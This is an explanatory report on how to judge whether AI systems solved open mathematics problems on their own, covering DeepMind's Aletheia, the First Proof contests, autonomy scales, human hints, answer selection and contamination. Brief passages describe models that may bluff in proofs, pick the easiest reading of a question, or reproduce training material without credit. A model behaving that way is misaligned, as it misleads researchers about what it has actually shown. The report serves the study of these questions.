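# Whether AI systems can solve open research problems on their own, and how to tell autonomous success from human-guided work

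## What does it mean for an AI system to solve a research problem on its own?

An open problem is a question that nobody has answered in the published literature. AI systems answered many of them in 2026. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists, among others, a disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Credit for such results varies widely. An internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had found the Riemann proof while working with Claude, a model from his employer, Anthropic. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that name the company, and no person, as author. Research consists of several jobs, and a machine may do some of them and not others, so whether it worked alone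 is a separate question for each job.

A language model is a program that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The prompt is the text it starts from, which includes the question and any instructions and references someone has supplied. A model by itself only continues text, so it needs a harness to work on a problem for hours. The harness is the code that sets the model's prompts, runs the searches and programs it requests, returns the results, and controls when to retry or stop. Liu gives the common definition of an agent as a model plus a harness. In practice, "agent" means a system that works through many steps without a person approving each one.

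People write the harness and put mathematical know-how into it. For example, Rethlas, an agent that Liu helped to build, has instruction files modeled on mathematicians' habits, including one for trying out toy examples. The definitions of autonomy below do not count this as human help because it is done before the agent receives the problem. Some agents write their proofs in Lean, proof-assistant software that accepts a proof only if every step follows by its rules. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches the claim in English.

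The word "open" also needs care. Thomas Bloom's online database of the questions Erdős posed lists some as open that somebody had already solved. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089. The mathematicians who wrote the remark seem not to have known that it settled an Erdős problem.

### One run of a mathematics agent

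Aletheia, the Google DeepMind agent that Feng and colleagues describe, has a fairly typical design. Its three parts all call a Gemini model. The Generator writes a candidate solution in ordinary mathematical prose, looking things up on the web. The Verifier checks the candidate for errors. If it finds any, the Reviser amends the text and the Verifier checks it again. The loop ends when the Verifier approves a solution. If the attempts reach a preset limit first, Aletheia returns no solution.

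The team uses a separate Verifier because they noticed that a model often identifies a flaw in a proof once it sees the proof without the long reasoning that led there. Feng and colleagues guess that training may reward bluffing, or that the reasoning may lend spurious support to a wrong conclusion. Rethlas also has a separate verifier, which starts afresh each round and sees only the proof and the references, while its generator keeps its notes from round to round.

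In February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof*. They had already solved all ten, and they kept the answers encrypted for about a week. The seventh question, in topology, is about which symmetry groups can belong to a certain kind of closed space. For *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) pasted it unchanged into two versions of Aletheia that ran on different Gemini models. The question took roughly ten times more computation than any earlier problem, partly because drafts needed many rounds to pass the Verifier.

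Both versions delivered a proof. A fixed follow-up prompt then had Gemini referee each one, call it correct, fixable or wrong, and typeset the result. One proof came back as fixable, and Gemini revised it. Only then did mathematicians read the two. All three experts judged the second version's proof correct. The revised one had a critical flaw: it relied on a divisibility claim that needs a finiteness condition, and the proof never established that condition. (On four of the ten questions both versions returned nothing, either with the message "No solution found" or by running out of time.)

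Nobody entered any mathematics between the question and the finished text, so the run was autonomous in an obvious sense. But the Verifier and a second automatic referee both accepted a false proof, and people had to decide which of the two proofs to believe.

### Which part of the research is autonomous

Producing a research result involves roughly seven jobs: choosing the problem, stating it precisely, picking an approach, finding the argument, checking it, judging what it is worth and writing it up. Abouzaid and colleagues instead divide research into three components, which are choosing questions, developing theories in which to answer them, and finding and proving the answers. First Proof tests only the last, which they call the most well-specified. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI systems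 can formulate conjectures and definitions. Lauren Williams, one of the First Proof organisers, complained to The Washington Post (2026) about the misconception that mathematicians simply pull conjectures from a box and try to prove them.

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, adds three stages after proof and verification: exposition, acceptance by other mathematicians, and absorption into the standard theory of the field, which is the slowest. Tao argues that authors and their tools cannot bring about acceptance by themselves. If "solving" includes acceptance, neither an AI system nor a person can solve a problem alone. Most claims of autonomy use a narrower definition, in which a problem is solved once somebody has a correct proof.

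Even in the narrower sense, the answer varies from task to task, as two papers that grew out of work with Aletheia illustrate. One calculates eigenweights, which are certain constants in arithmetic geometry. The other, by Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo, proves bounds on independent sets, which are sets of points in a network with no two neighbours among them.

| Job | Eigenweights paper | Independent sets paper |
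|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | People: it arose in earlier work by three mathematicians | Lee and Seo |
| Stating it | People, in three successive queries | Lee and Seo |
| Picking the approach | Aletheia, with tools from another field | Aletheia, for the harder of two results |
| Finding the argument | Aletheia | A Gemini model for the first result; Lee and Seo for the details of the harder one |
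| Checking it | Aletheia's Verifier; the human author answers for the result | Lee and Seo |
| Judging its worth | People | People |
| Writing it up | A person | Lee and Seo |

Feng and colleagues describe the eigenweights paper as the product of AI "without any human intervention". That is true of the approach and the argument. The tools came from algebraic combinatorics, which the mathematicians behind the original question did not know well, so the queries probably did not contain a hidden hint. But a person wrote the final text, on the principle that an author must be accountable for everything in a paper and a machine cannot be. In Lee and Seo's paper, the AI supplied the overall strategy for the harder result and people worked out the details, the reverse of what one might expect.

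A result can also pass a formal check without solving the problem. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues, 2026) collects 29 open problems. Solving most of them means finding a natural rule that explains the coefficients of a family of polynomials by showing what they count. Anyone can contrive a rule that reproduces the coefficients by sorting objects into groups of the right sizes. Even if a Lean proof certified that such a rule always gives the right polynomials, the problem would remain unsolved because the rule explains nothing. The mathematicians whom Cainelli and colleagues consulted knew of no formal criterion that separates a natural rule from a contrived one, so submissions go through an automatic checker and a language model acting as judge, and then an expert has to review them.

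### First Proof's definition

The rules of the First Proof contest, which Feng and colleagues quote from the organisers' website in their report, require a system to produce its proof autonomously, without relying on people for "any mathematical idea or content" or for help in isolating the core of the problem. A person who tells the system which lemma is the hard one gives it no step of the proof, but may have done much of the work by finding that lemma.

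Some cases remain unclear under this wording. For example, a human reader might ask the system to clarify a technical point, and the system might then tighten its argument, as authors do in peer review. Feng and colleagues think the result could still count as autonomous if the full transcript is public and observers agree that the question contained no mathematics. But they concede that on problems of this level, only an expert knows which point to question.

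Choosing the best of several attempts is another form of human input. They read the rules as allowing it, but say it could give a huge advantage that has little to do with what the system can do. No human intervened while their own system produced its proofs, but they used their expertise to name a preferred solution for each problem. OpenAI went further. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* reports that the company acknowledged its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts, which the newsletter calls strictly against the rules. Even if such a suggestion contains no mathematics, deciding which strategy to retry takes mathematical judgment.

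For the second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues relied on a fixed procedure instead of judgement to establish autonomy. They ran every system themselves, gave it ten problems as text files and collected what it returned within 24 hours, with no further interaction. They describe the autonomy of the systems as "not verified" in the first batch and "near-guaranteed" in the second. This definition of autonomy is about as clear as one can be, but it works only for problems that somebody has already chosen and stated.

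### Google DeepMind's two scales

A yes-or-no rule suits a contest. For published papers, Feng and colleagues propose two separate scales, on the model of the levels that car engineers use for self-driving vehicles. The first grades autonomy with three letters:

- **H, primarily human.** People produce the core mathematics. AI at most searches the literature, does basic calculations or writes routine proofs that the authors could have supplied.
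- **C, collaboration.** People and AI each contribute something essential.
- **A, essentially autonomous.** AI generates the core mathematics without any essential human intervention. Posing the question does not count against an A, and neither does writing the paper or correcting minor inaccuracies.

The awkward cases lie between H and C. A conversation with a model may lead a mathematician to the key idea or the decisive reference even though the model contributes no mathematics of its own. Feng and colleagues call this "inspiration" and class it as H, even if the research might never have happened without it. Their H is harder to accept for a study of algorithms for decision problems under uncertainty. Aletheia proved a better bound than any of the mathematicians who had tried, and the study adopted its argument. Feng and colleagues chose H because the AI part is a small part of the paper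 and its human authors could have supplied it. Those authors could have supplied a bound good enough for their purpose, but they had not found the one Aletheia proved.

The second scale grades the significance of the result, whoever produced it.

| Level | What it requires | Examples from Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0, negligible novelty | Suitable for an olympiad or a doctoral student's exercise | Erdős problems 652, 654 and 1040 (A0) |
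| 1, minor novelty | New, but below the standard of a professional paper | Erdős problem 1051 (A1) |
| 2, publication grade | Publishable in a research journal in good standing | Eigenweights (A2); independent sets (C2); decision problems (H2) |
| 3, major advance | Work of the kind that the five leading general journals publish | None of their own |
| 4, landmark breakthrough | Of importance to a whole generation, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | None of their own |

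Having two scales separates how autonomously a result was produced from how much it matters. An A0 result is the work of a machine but hardly matters to mathematics. The A also doesn't guarantee that the result was new. Feng and colleagues also give an A0 to their solution of Erdős problem 935, for which they later found an earlier solution in the literature.

The upper levels are imprecise. Level 2 covers nearly everything that professional mathematicians publish, from minor papers to very influential ones, and Feng and colleagues warn readers not to take an A2 as a sign that AI has caught up with human mathematicians. Levels 2 and 3 also depend on journal review, which typically takes more than a year, so a level assigned when a result is announced is a forecast. Here, DeepMind's own team made that forecast. In early 2026 the team knew of no autonomous result close to level 3. But Liu reports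 that many mathematicians think the unit distance disproof from May is worthy of a top journal such as the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the five.

Other scales rate only autonomy, and their levels are not equivalent. Level 4 out of 5 in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a system that runs a research programme within a broad domain that people define. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 4, and a person still steers and audits at the top level. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) keeps a system at L2, however much of the work it does, as long as people must assess whether its results are valid and new. The eigenweights paper, which DeepMind rates A, would be L2 work by that test. The scales differ on whether checking the results is part of solving the problem, and a level number alone doesn't show this.

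### Grading each stage separately

The obvious remedy is to stop looking for one grade. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, do this for recent AI-assisted results in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression. They use a separate scale for each stage:

- **F, formulation,** runs from F-0, where a person supplied the question, through F-1, where AI materially reshaped it, to F-2, where AI came up with it.
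- **S, solution,** distinguishes direct prompting (S-0), a sustained exchange with researchers (S-1) and a harness or agent (S-2).
- **A, analytical verification,** has nothing to do with DeepMind's A. At A-0 nobody has completely checked the reasoning. Then come checks by the authors (A-1), by an independent expert (A-2) and by a proof assistant such as Lean (A-3).
- **N, numerical certification,** grades computations from N-0 to N-3. It is separate because a flawless computation proves nothing about a theorem if the reasoning that connects the two is wrong.
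- **T, translation,** records who wrote the explanation: the machine (T-0), authors revising a machine's draft (T-1) or people (T-2).

Results that could share a headline rate quite differently on these scales. Dimitris Papailiopoulos used agents to estimate the capacity of a channel that loses bits at random. The agents developed the arguments, reviewed one another's proofs and drafted the manuscript. Papailiopoulos posed the question, steered the agents, and later wrote about not fully understanding the proof. Tian and Narayanan infer a rating of A-0 for this work. Vincent Tan, who used similar models for two papers on a channel that two senders share, reports personally verifying every statement, which makes those papers A-1.

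How much AI systems do on their own can vary within a single paper. Hessam Mahdavifar and Ahmad Beirami's paper proves the Courtade–Kumar conjecture, which concerns the one-bit summary of a message that keeps the most information through noise. AI systems produced the proof under the two researchers' high-level direction, and Lean has checked it. The paper also extends the question to summaries of several bits. For that part, the researchers chose the constructions and directed the investigation themselves.

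Tian and Narayanan see no use in a percentage split between human and machine either. Hours spent, length of text, number of proof steps and originality would each give a different figure, and one short lemma may make the whole theorem possible. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and search, takes a similar view of engineering work. It rates AI's autonomy in the team's own tasks as high for running experiments and much lower for designing model architectures. It concludes that autonomy should be judged task by task, and that one grade for the whole workflow would mislead.

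All 24 entries in Tian and Narayanan's table are F-0, meaning that people supplied the question. An F-0 result can still get an A from DeepMind, which disregards who posed the problem. The table is weak evidence about what questions AI systems could come up with, because Tian and Narayanan picked their cases as illustrations and an author may not want to admit that the question came from a machine.

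Tao complains that announcements often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human scaffolding and the computing cost. The survey supports his complaint about human involvement. In 11 of its 24 entries, the solution column has only a dash because the public account does not make clear whether the model answered a direct prompt, worked through a long exchange with the researchers or ran inside a harness. An outsider cannot tell how much of each of those results came from the model.

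## How can human help enter a result that is reported as autonomous?

People can contribute a lot to a proof without writing any of it. They choose and word the problem, may give hints or redirect the search while the system is working, and afterwards select and repair its output. The model may also have been exposed to the solution, or much of it, in someone else's work. Most definitions of autonomy allow at least some of this, so a result can meet the definition and still depend heavily on human help.

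### Choosing and wording the problem

An AI system that solves few problems will look reliable if someone gives it only problems it can probably solve. Feng and colleagues write that autonomous successes were rare in their experience, and that finding them may take an "apt intuition" for what the models can do. Three of their papers came from a wider test on research problems, most of which the models made no progress on without help.

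For the eigenweights paper, one of the three, the test included a family of eigenweights whose values the mathematicians already knew. The first models failed on it, but a later model got it right with an argument the mathematicians preferred to their own. The team then gave Aletheia the general question. Aletheia produced the general proof, but the team already had good reason to think the question was within reach. DeepMind's A grade doesn't reflect this.

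The list from which people choose problems also matters. Thomas Bloom has criticised the use of the Erdős database as a measure of AI progress. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that, with a few exceptions such as the unit distance conjecture, many of the problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only a straightforward change to a well-known technique. A proof is no less the machine's work because people chose the problem well, but it is poor evidence of what the machine would do with the next problem.

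The wording of a prompt can decide whether a run succeeds. In December 2025 Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, began giving batches of Erdős problems to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They noticed that the model made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Barreto describes the prompts they used instead as "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is". Such a prompt contains no mathematics, but people had to discover that it works. This is an anecdote, not a controlled comparison, so it doesn't show how large the effect is.

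Human help can also enter through the wording of the problem. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running Aletheia on the 700 problems that Bloom's database then marked as open. The team judged 63 of its answers technically correct, but 50 of those answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask. Often a technical term had two accepted meanings, and nobody had given Aletheia the conventions that Bloom's site follows. The team also noticed that the model tends to choose whichever reading is easiest to answer. Someone who knows the field can therefore prevent a trivial answer by adding a one-sentence definition. If they add it after seeing a trivial answer, it is hard to say whether they are still stating the problem or already steering the system.

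Humans can also help by revealing that a solution exists. A solver that does not know whether a statement is true has to divide its effort between proving it and looking for a counterexample, and may reasonably give up on both. Anyone who attempted the first batch of First Proof questions knew that each had a proof of roughly five pages or less. In a case from *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), the researcher picked a theorem they had already proved but never written up. The opening prompt asked the AI to plan a paper showing that two kinds of search problem are equivalent. The AI then proved the equivalence independently, which the case study lists as "Autonomous Proof Discovery", although it never had to find out whether the equivalence was true.

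Even a rumour can help, by persuading people to commit computing power to a problem. In *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, Awan (2026) reports that OpenAI set its agents to work on the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions, partly because of a rumour that somebody had solved two of them.

### Hints, follow-up prompts and redirected computers

The most obvious hint a person can give is which approach to try. Suppose a problem has 50 plausible approaches, each costs $1,000 of computing to explore, and exactly one works. Exploring them all costs $50,000, but if a person names the right one, the cost falls to $1,000.

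If only one of 50 approaches works, a person who tells the system which one reduces the number it has to try by at most 50-fold. A system that tries them in random order would need 25.5 attempts on average, so the average saving is about 25-fold. The hint saves nothing if the system would have started with the right approach anyway. A person can also help without knowing the answer. Someone who can only tell that 25 of the approaches are hopeless still halves the number to try in a full search.

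Experiments on questions with known answers give some idea of how much hints help. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, showed language models part of a worked solution along with each question and varied how much of it was visible. In one version, they hid a random share of the solution's words and tested a family of models called Delphi on grade-school word problems. Without a hint, the models scored close to zero until the computation used to train them reached 10^22 operations. With half of the words visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 operations, roughly a thousandth as much, scored above 7%.

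Van Adrichem and colleagues found that giving a model a bigger hint has much the same effect as using a bigger model. The kind of hint also mattered. When the models saw the beginning of the solution instead of scattered words, accuracy barely changed until most of the solution was visible.

*Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested current models on puzzles from an online community, some of which came with hints from the person who posted them. Removing the hints from 40 such puzzles lowered the score of GPT-6.1 Sol by 10.5 percentage points and that of Claude Opus 5.5 by 15. Nearly all of the loss came from puzzles with two or more hints, on which the scores fell by 23.5 and 26.3 points respectively. On puzzles with a single hint, the scores changed by at most 4.8 points. The sample is small and the puzzles were not open problems, so the figures can't be applied to research. They do suggest that several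 small hints can matter much more than one, which is a reason to examine the whole exchange with a model and not just the first prompt.

Some follow-up prompts contribute much more than others. Price would ask a chatbot for a solution, paste the answer into a fresh chat for the model to check, and repeat this until the solution looked workable. Quanta Magazine points out that companies' harnesses automate much the same loop. Price admits to not knowing enough mathematics to verify the results, so these prompts probably contributed little mathematics.

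An expert's follow-up prompts can also contribute to the result. The researcher in the Gemini case needed eight prompts to produce the paper, not counting requests to compile it. The AI's proof of one corollary assumed that one class of problems lies inside another, which nobody has proved. The researcher pointed this out, and the AI replaced the step with a valid one on its own. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* files this under "Self-Correction", although a person found the error, and finding an error in a plausible argument is often harder than fixing it.

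OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that for some attempts, staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of a proof after experts had commented on it. OpenAI says this was to make the reasoning easier to verify, but such a request also directs the model to the step an expert doubts. When Abouzaid and colleagues, who organised First Proof, tested their questions beforehand, they gave the models one attempt each and no follow-ups. They expected that some back-and-forth would have produced better answers. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, asked in Scientific American how anyone can tell people's share of the work from the AI's once people take part.

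People can also steer a system by moving computing power, without giving it any hints about the mathematics. In the illustration above, a person who watches all 50 approaches for a day, stops 49 of them and gives their computers to the last has in effect named the approach a day into the run. OpenAI helped in this way when it suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful, and when, as Awan reports it, it took agents off other Millennium Prize problems and put them on Navier–Stokes after an encouraging result on a related equation. Such a decision would count as part of the system if the harness made it by a fixed rule, but when staff make it, the result depends partly on their judgement of what looks promising.

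### Picking out the good answer and repairing it

Suppose a system has a 0.5% chance of solving a certain problem in a single run. The chance that 300 independent runs all fail is 0.995^300, or about 22%, so there is about a 78% chance that at least one of them produces a correct proof.

Someone or something still has to find a correct proof among the 300 runs, which on average contain 1.5 correct proofs and 298.5 failures. If Lean checks the proofs, this step needs no person, and it is fair to say that the runs and the checker together solve the problem 78% of the time. An automatic referee that reads ordinary prose is less reliable. If each failed run ended in a false proof and the referee wrongly passed 5% of those, about 15 false proofs would pass along with the one or two correct ones, and an expert would have to sort them out. In the Erdős study, people graded 200 answers that Aletheia's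 Verifier had passed and found 137 fundamentally flawed.

Selecting the best answers from even a few runs can noticeably improve the reported result. DeepMind's headline result on First Proof was six correct answers out of ten, counting the better of two runs on each question. By the experts' majority verdict, one run had four correct answers and the other had five. OpenAI likewise presented the best of a few attempts on some problems, "selected by human judgment". Its attempts came from successive versions of a model that was still in training, so the number of tries is hard to determine. Luck also plays a part on harder problems. In extra attempts on the *FrontierMath Erdős* problems, GPT-6 Astra solved each of two conjectures in only one of three tries.

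Once people have chosen an answer, they may repair it. Feng and colleagues rewrote Aletheia's solutions for publication and corrected what they call minor inaccuracies. They also released the raw outputs with remarks on the errors, so readers can compare the two versions. But experts do not always agree on what is minor. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first solution to Erdős problem 1051. Four accepted it, but the fifth marked it wrong because it justified an important step only by appealing to "standard comparison theorems", with no proof or citation. The graders never resolved the disagreement, so the team published the output of another run, made for a separate experiment.

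DeepMind regards that result as one of its cleaner autonomous ones, yet the episode involved both selection and a dispute over a gap. How much a person helps by repairing a gap depends on what is missing. It might be a reference that any graduate student could supply, or it might be the whole difficulty of the problem. Someone who sees only the finished paper cannot tell which kind of gap was repaired.

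### Solutions the model may already have read

The best-known case of a literature search being presented as a discovery came from OpenAI in October 2025. The mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open" and significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, made a stronger claim: "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Weil added that all of them had been open for decades. Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found existing references that solved the problems, and Weil deleted the post.

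Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, accused the model of scraping answers off the internet and passing them off as its own. That seems unfair to the model, because the false claim came from an executive's summary. Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney's section of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) correctly describes the work as finding published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved. They also point out that mathematicians waste effort on problems that turn out to be already solved, so finding these papers was useful.

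People have repeatedly mistaken AI solutions for new results. On Christmas morning Barreto announced that an AI system had solved Erdős problem 333 fully autonomously. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in a 1977 paper. Problem 397 was nearly identical to a question on the 2012 test for selecting China's olympiad team. Feng and colleagues at one point counted nine new autonomous solutions among Aletheia's answers to the 700 problems. By the final version of their paper the count had fallen to four, because of what they found in the literature rather than errors in the mathematics.

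In these cases somebody eventually found the earlier source. A source is harder to find when the model draws on its training data and nothing in the output shows it. Feng and colleagues use the term "subconscious plagiarism" for an AI reproducing knowledge from its training without acknowledging the source. The term is a metaphor and doesn't imply an intention to deceive. For four problems that Aletheia solved and that already had published solutions, they searched the logs of its reasoning and found no direct copying from those papers. But the model could still have picked up the solutions during training or through some intermediate source. Checking a proof in Lean can't rule this out either, because a copied proof is as valid as an original one.

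Much of what a model takes from the literature falls short of a full solution. Adamczewski and Bloom describe contamination as a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a whole solution from its training data. Towards the other, it recombines known results in ways that would count as legitimate research if a person did it. Erdős problem 728 lies somewhere in between. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), it was the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously and for which nobody has found an earlier solution. Tao vouched for the autonomy. A forum member known for tracking down old papers looked for an earlier solution and found none, though the write-up acknowledges that such a search can never prove that none exists. Barreto, who announced the result and later co-wrote the DeepMind study, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human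 work, and the study names Carl Pomerance as the apparent inspiration.

Human help can also enter through unpublished work. Researchers now paste drafts into commercial AI tools, and depending on their settings and the provider's terms, the provider may keep the text or train on it. While preparing First Proof, Abouzaid and colleagues switched off the option to share their chats for training, but knew that Google would still keep them for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. A model trained on a draft could in principle learn the entire solution from it, and outsiders have almost no way to check whether this happened. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, for example, Tristan Buckmaster asked whether drafts he had put into OpenAI's coding tool had reached its model, and OpenAI replied that they could not have.

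### Tao's four weaknesses and Epoch AI's fifth

Tao spoke about AI at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July 2026. In the essay based on that lecture, Tao writes that most of the evidence about what AI can do in mathematics does not come from controlled conditions. The essay names four weaknesses:

- Reporting bias. People announce successes and keep quiet about failures.
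- Undisclosed cost. Announcements frequently omit the number of attempts and the computing power they used.
- Human scaffolding. Readers often don't learn how much people guided the system.
- Contamination. It is often unclear how much of the solution was already in the literature.

A report can conceal human help by omitting the system's failures or the number of attempts, as well as by omitting the help itself. Readers need the failures to see how carefully someone chose the problem, and the number of attempts to tell whether the published proof was the first answer or the best of 300.

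Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth weakness, which is that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems. (Tom Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, an organisation that tests AI models.) They mainly want to know when models became able to prove such results and which models are best at it, but the comparison would also help in judging autonomy. If one company's model solves a problem, the credit may belong to the model or to the people who ran it. Giving the same text to other models under the same conditions is one way to start separating the two.

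Their own benchmark deals with most of the list by fixing the conditions in advance. It has 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Each model gets one unguided attempt at each conjecture, with the same budget and inside a published harness. The model may prove or disprove the conjecture, so the question doesn't give away which is right. They address contamination, the remaining item, by using open problems, since a model cannot have memorised a solution that nobody has written. They admit that a solution might still be a slight variation on existing work. A benchmark also can't settle how a company got an earlier result. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* notes that the most impressive results so far have come from within AI companies, which have disclosed little about the experiments behind them.

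### Human mathematicians get help too

By a strict enough standard, no mathematician has ever solved a problem alone. Supervisors give students problems they think the students can solve, colleagues suggest approaches, and everyone relies on the literature. People also return to problems they had abandoned when they hear rumours of a breakthrough. Abouzaid and colleagues cite Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which was possible only because William Thurston had developed a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a way to describe how they change. Adamczewski and Bloom say solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed.

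One could try to remove the human knowledge that a system inherits. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes an "AlphaZero Test", proposed by the mathematician Peter Sarnak, in which a theorem prover would have to prove or disprove the Ramanujan conjecture, a famous statement in number theory, from its elementary formulation, with no outside data or existing theory. The result would be interesting, but human mathematicians do not work that way, so failing the test would not show that a system is less autonomous than they are.

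I think this objection succeeds against any standard that forbids published theory or a problem posed by someone else.

Human mathematicians also get help, but that is a much weaker defence of unmentioned help than of disclosed help. When a colleague tells a mathematician which approach to try, or fills a serious gap in the proof, the mathematician thanks the colleague in the paper or names them as a co-author. Readers then know who did what, and they don't think less of the theorem. The same custom would let an AI company use as many hints as it liked, as long as it listed them.

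The comparison with people also fails in two ways. No mathematician makes 300 independent attempts at a problem and has somebody else pick out the one that worked. Mathematicians can also usually say where they learned an argument, whereas a model's output may carry no trace of its source. Feng and colleagues say that, in their experience, human results very rarely turn out to duplicate the literature as these AI results did. They suspect one reason is that the AI solutions are simple and would have attracted no attention if a person had found them.

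## How do AI systems do on unpublished research problems when nobody may help them?

AI systems do well on unpublished research problems without help, and they improved quickly during 2026. The best evidence comes from First Proof, a project that Abouzaid and colleagues began in February with ten questions from their own research. The organisers have since run two more batches, operating the AI systems themselves so that nobody could help. The best system correctly answered six of ten problems in June and nine of ten in October. However, people had already solved these problems, so the scores mostly measure how well AI systems find proofs that exist and are weaker evidence of how they would do on open problems.

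### February: no rules and no grades

Each of the first ten questions was roughly the size of a lemma, an intermediate result used to prove a larger theorem. Until the solutions came out, anyone could enter with any AI system and as much human help as they liked. The organisers did not grade the answers, but mathematicians discussed them on a message board.

Before the release, the organisers tried the ten questions on two public models, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, and got two correct answers. *First Proof Solutions and Comments* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) discusses the best of these responses alongside the human proofs. Google DeepMind's Aletheia later answered six questions correctly, although the experts disagreed about one of the six.

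OpenAI believes that at least five of its internal model's answers are probably correct. It had also expected the answer to problem 2 to be correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, recalls that the model could already solve two problems when the questions came out and solved at least three more as training continued.

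The scores of six, five and two can't be ranked directly because they come from three different tests. The public models had one attempt at each question, Aletheia had two, and OpenAI's model had an unstated number, with some prompting from staff. OpenAI later published examples of prompts that "aim to simulate" these exchanges, but outsiders still can't tell how much the staff contributed without the transcript. No single panel of referees judged all the answers, either.

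According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers also found some solutions nearly impossible to vet, and in some cases they could not easily tell how much mathematicians had guided the AI.

### June: the organisers run the code

For the second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues took control of each stage, starting with the problems. They asked mathematicians in many fields for results with a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online. The contributors agreed not to work or consult for AI companies until the end of September. They also could not discuss their problems with an AI system unless its provider kept no copy of what they typed ("zero data retention").

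In late April the contributors tried their problems on several public models under that arrangement, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organisers dropped two problems because a model immediately reduced one to a published theorem and a model's search found a paper from which the other followed quickly. The models solved none of the ten problems that the organisers kept. The batch therefore leans towards problems that are hard for AI systems, and a random sample of unpublished lemmas might have produced higher scores.

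Entrants had to hand over their code, which could call only publicly available models, so Aletheia could not take part. The organisers ran each harness on a fresh rented computer and gave it 24 hours with no limit on computation. The harness could call its models and fetch papers from the internet, but only the operator could connect to the machine. The models ran on the AI companies' servers, which may be why the organisers do not quite guarantee the systems' autonomy.

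Thirty mathematicians then refereed the answers, with two or three assigned to each. They knew the systems only by animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. They could rate a solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or fit for rejection. The organisers told them to consider revisions minor if they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the error without anyone reviewing the correction. The top two ratings count as a pass. A correct and comprehensible proof had to receive at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or references, so a pass means little more than that the mathematics is correct or easy to fix.

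Nature described this as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

### Seventeen passes out of 39

Four systems took part. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with one general prompt for all ten problems, and three academic teams entered harnesses.

| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
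| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

The systems produced 39 solutions. Of these, 17 passed, 3 needed major revisions and 19 failed outright. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution.

Reports differ on the best score, which was ProofCouncil's. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives it as "six or seven" because errors on OpenAI's side kept ProofCouncil from producing anything for problem 6. Abouzaid and colleagues think it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have solved the problem, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did and ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT on all the others. That is a reasonable guess, but ProofCouncil's actual score was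 six. Momus also had technical trouble, so its single pass may understate what it can do.

UCLA's harness passed the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro but cost about 41 times as much. The ProofCouncil harness cost about 27 times as much as ChatGPT and solved two problems that ChatGPT did not.

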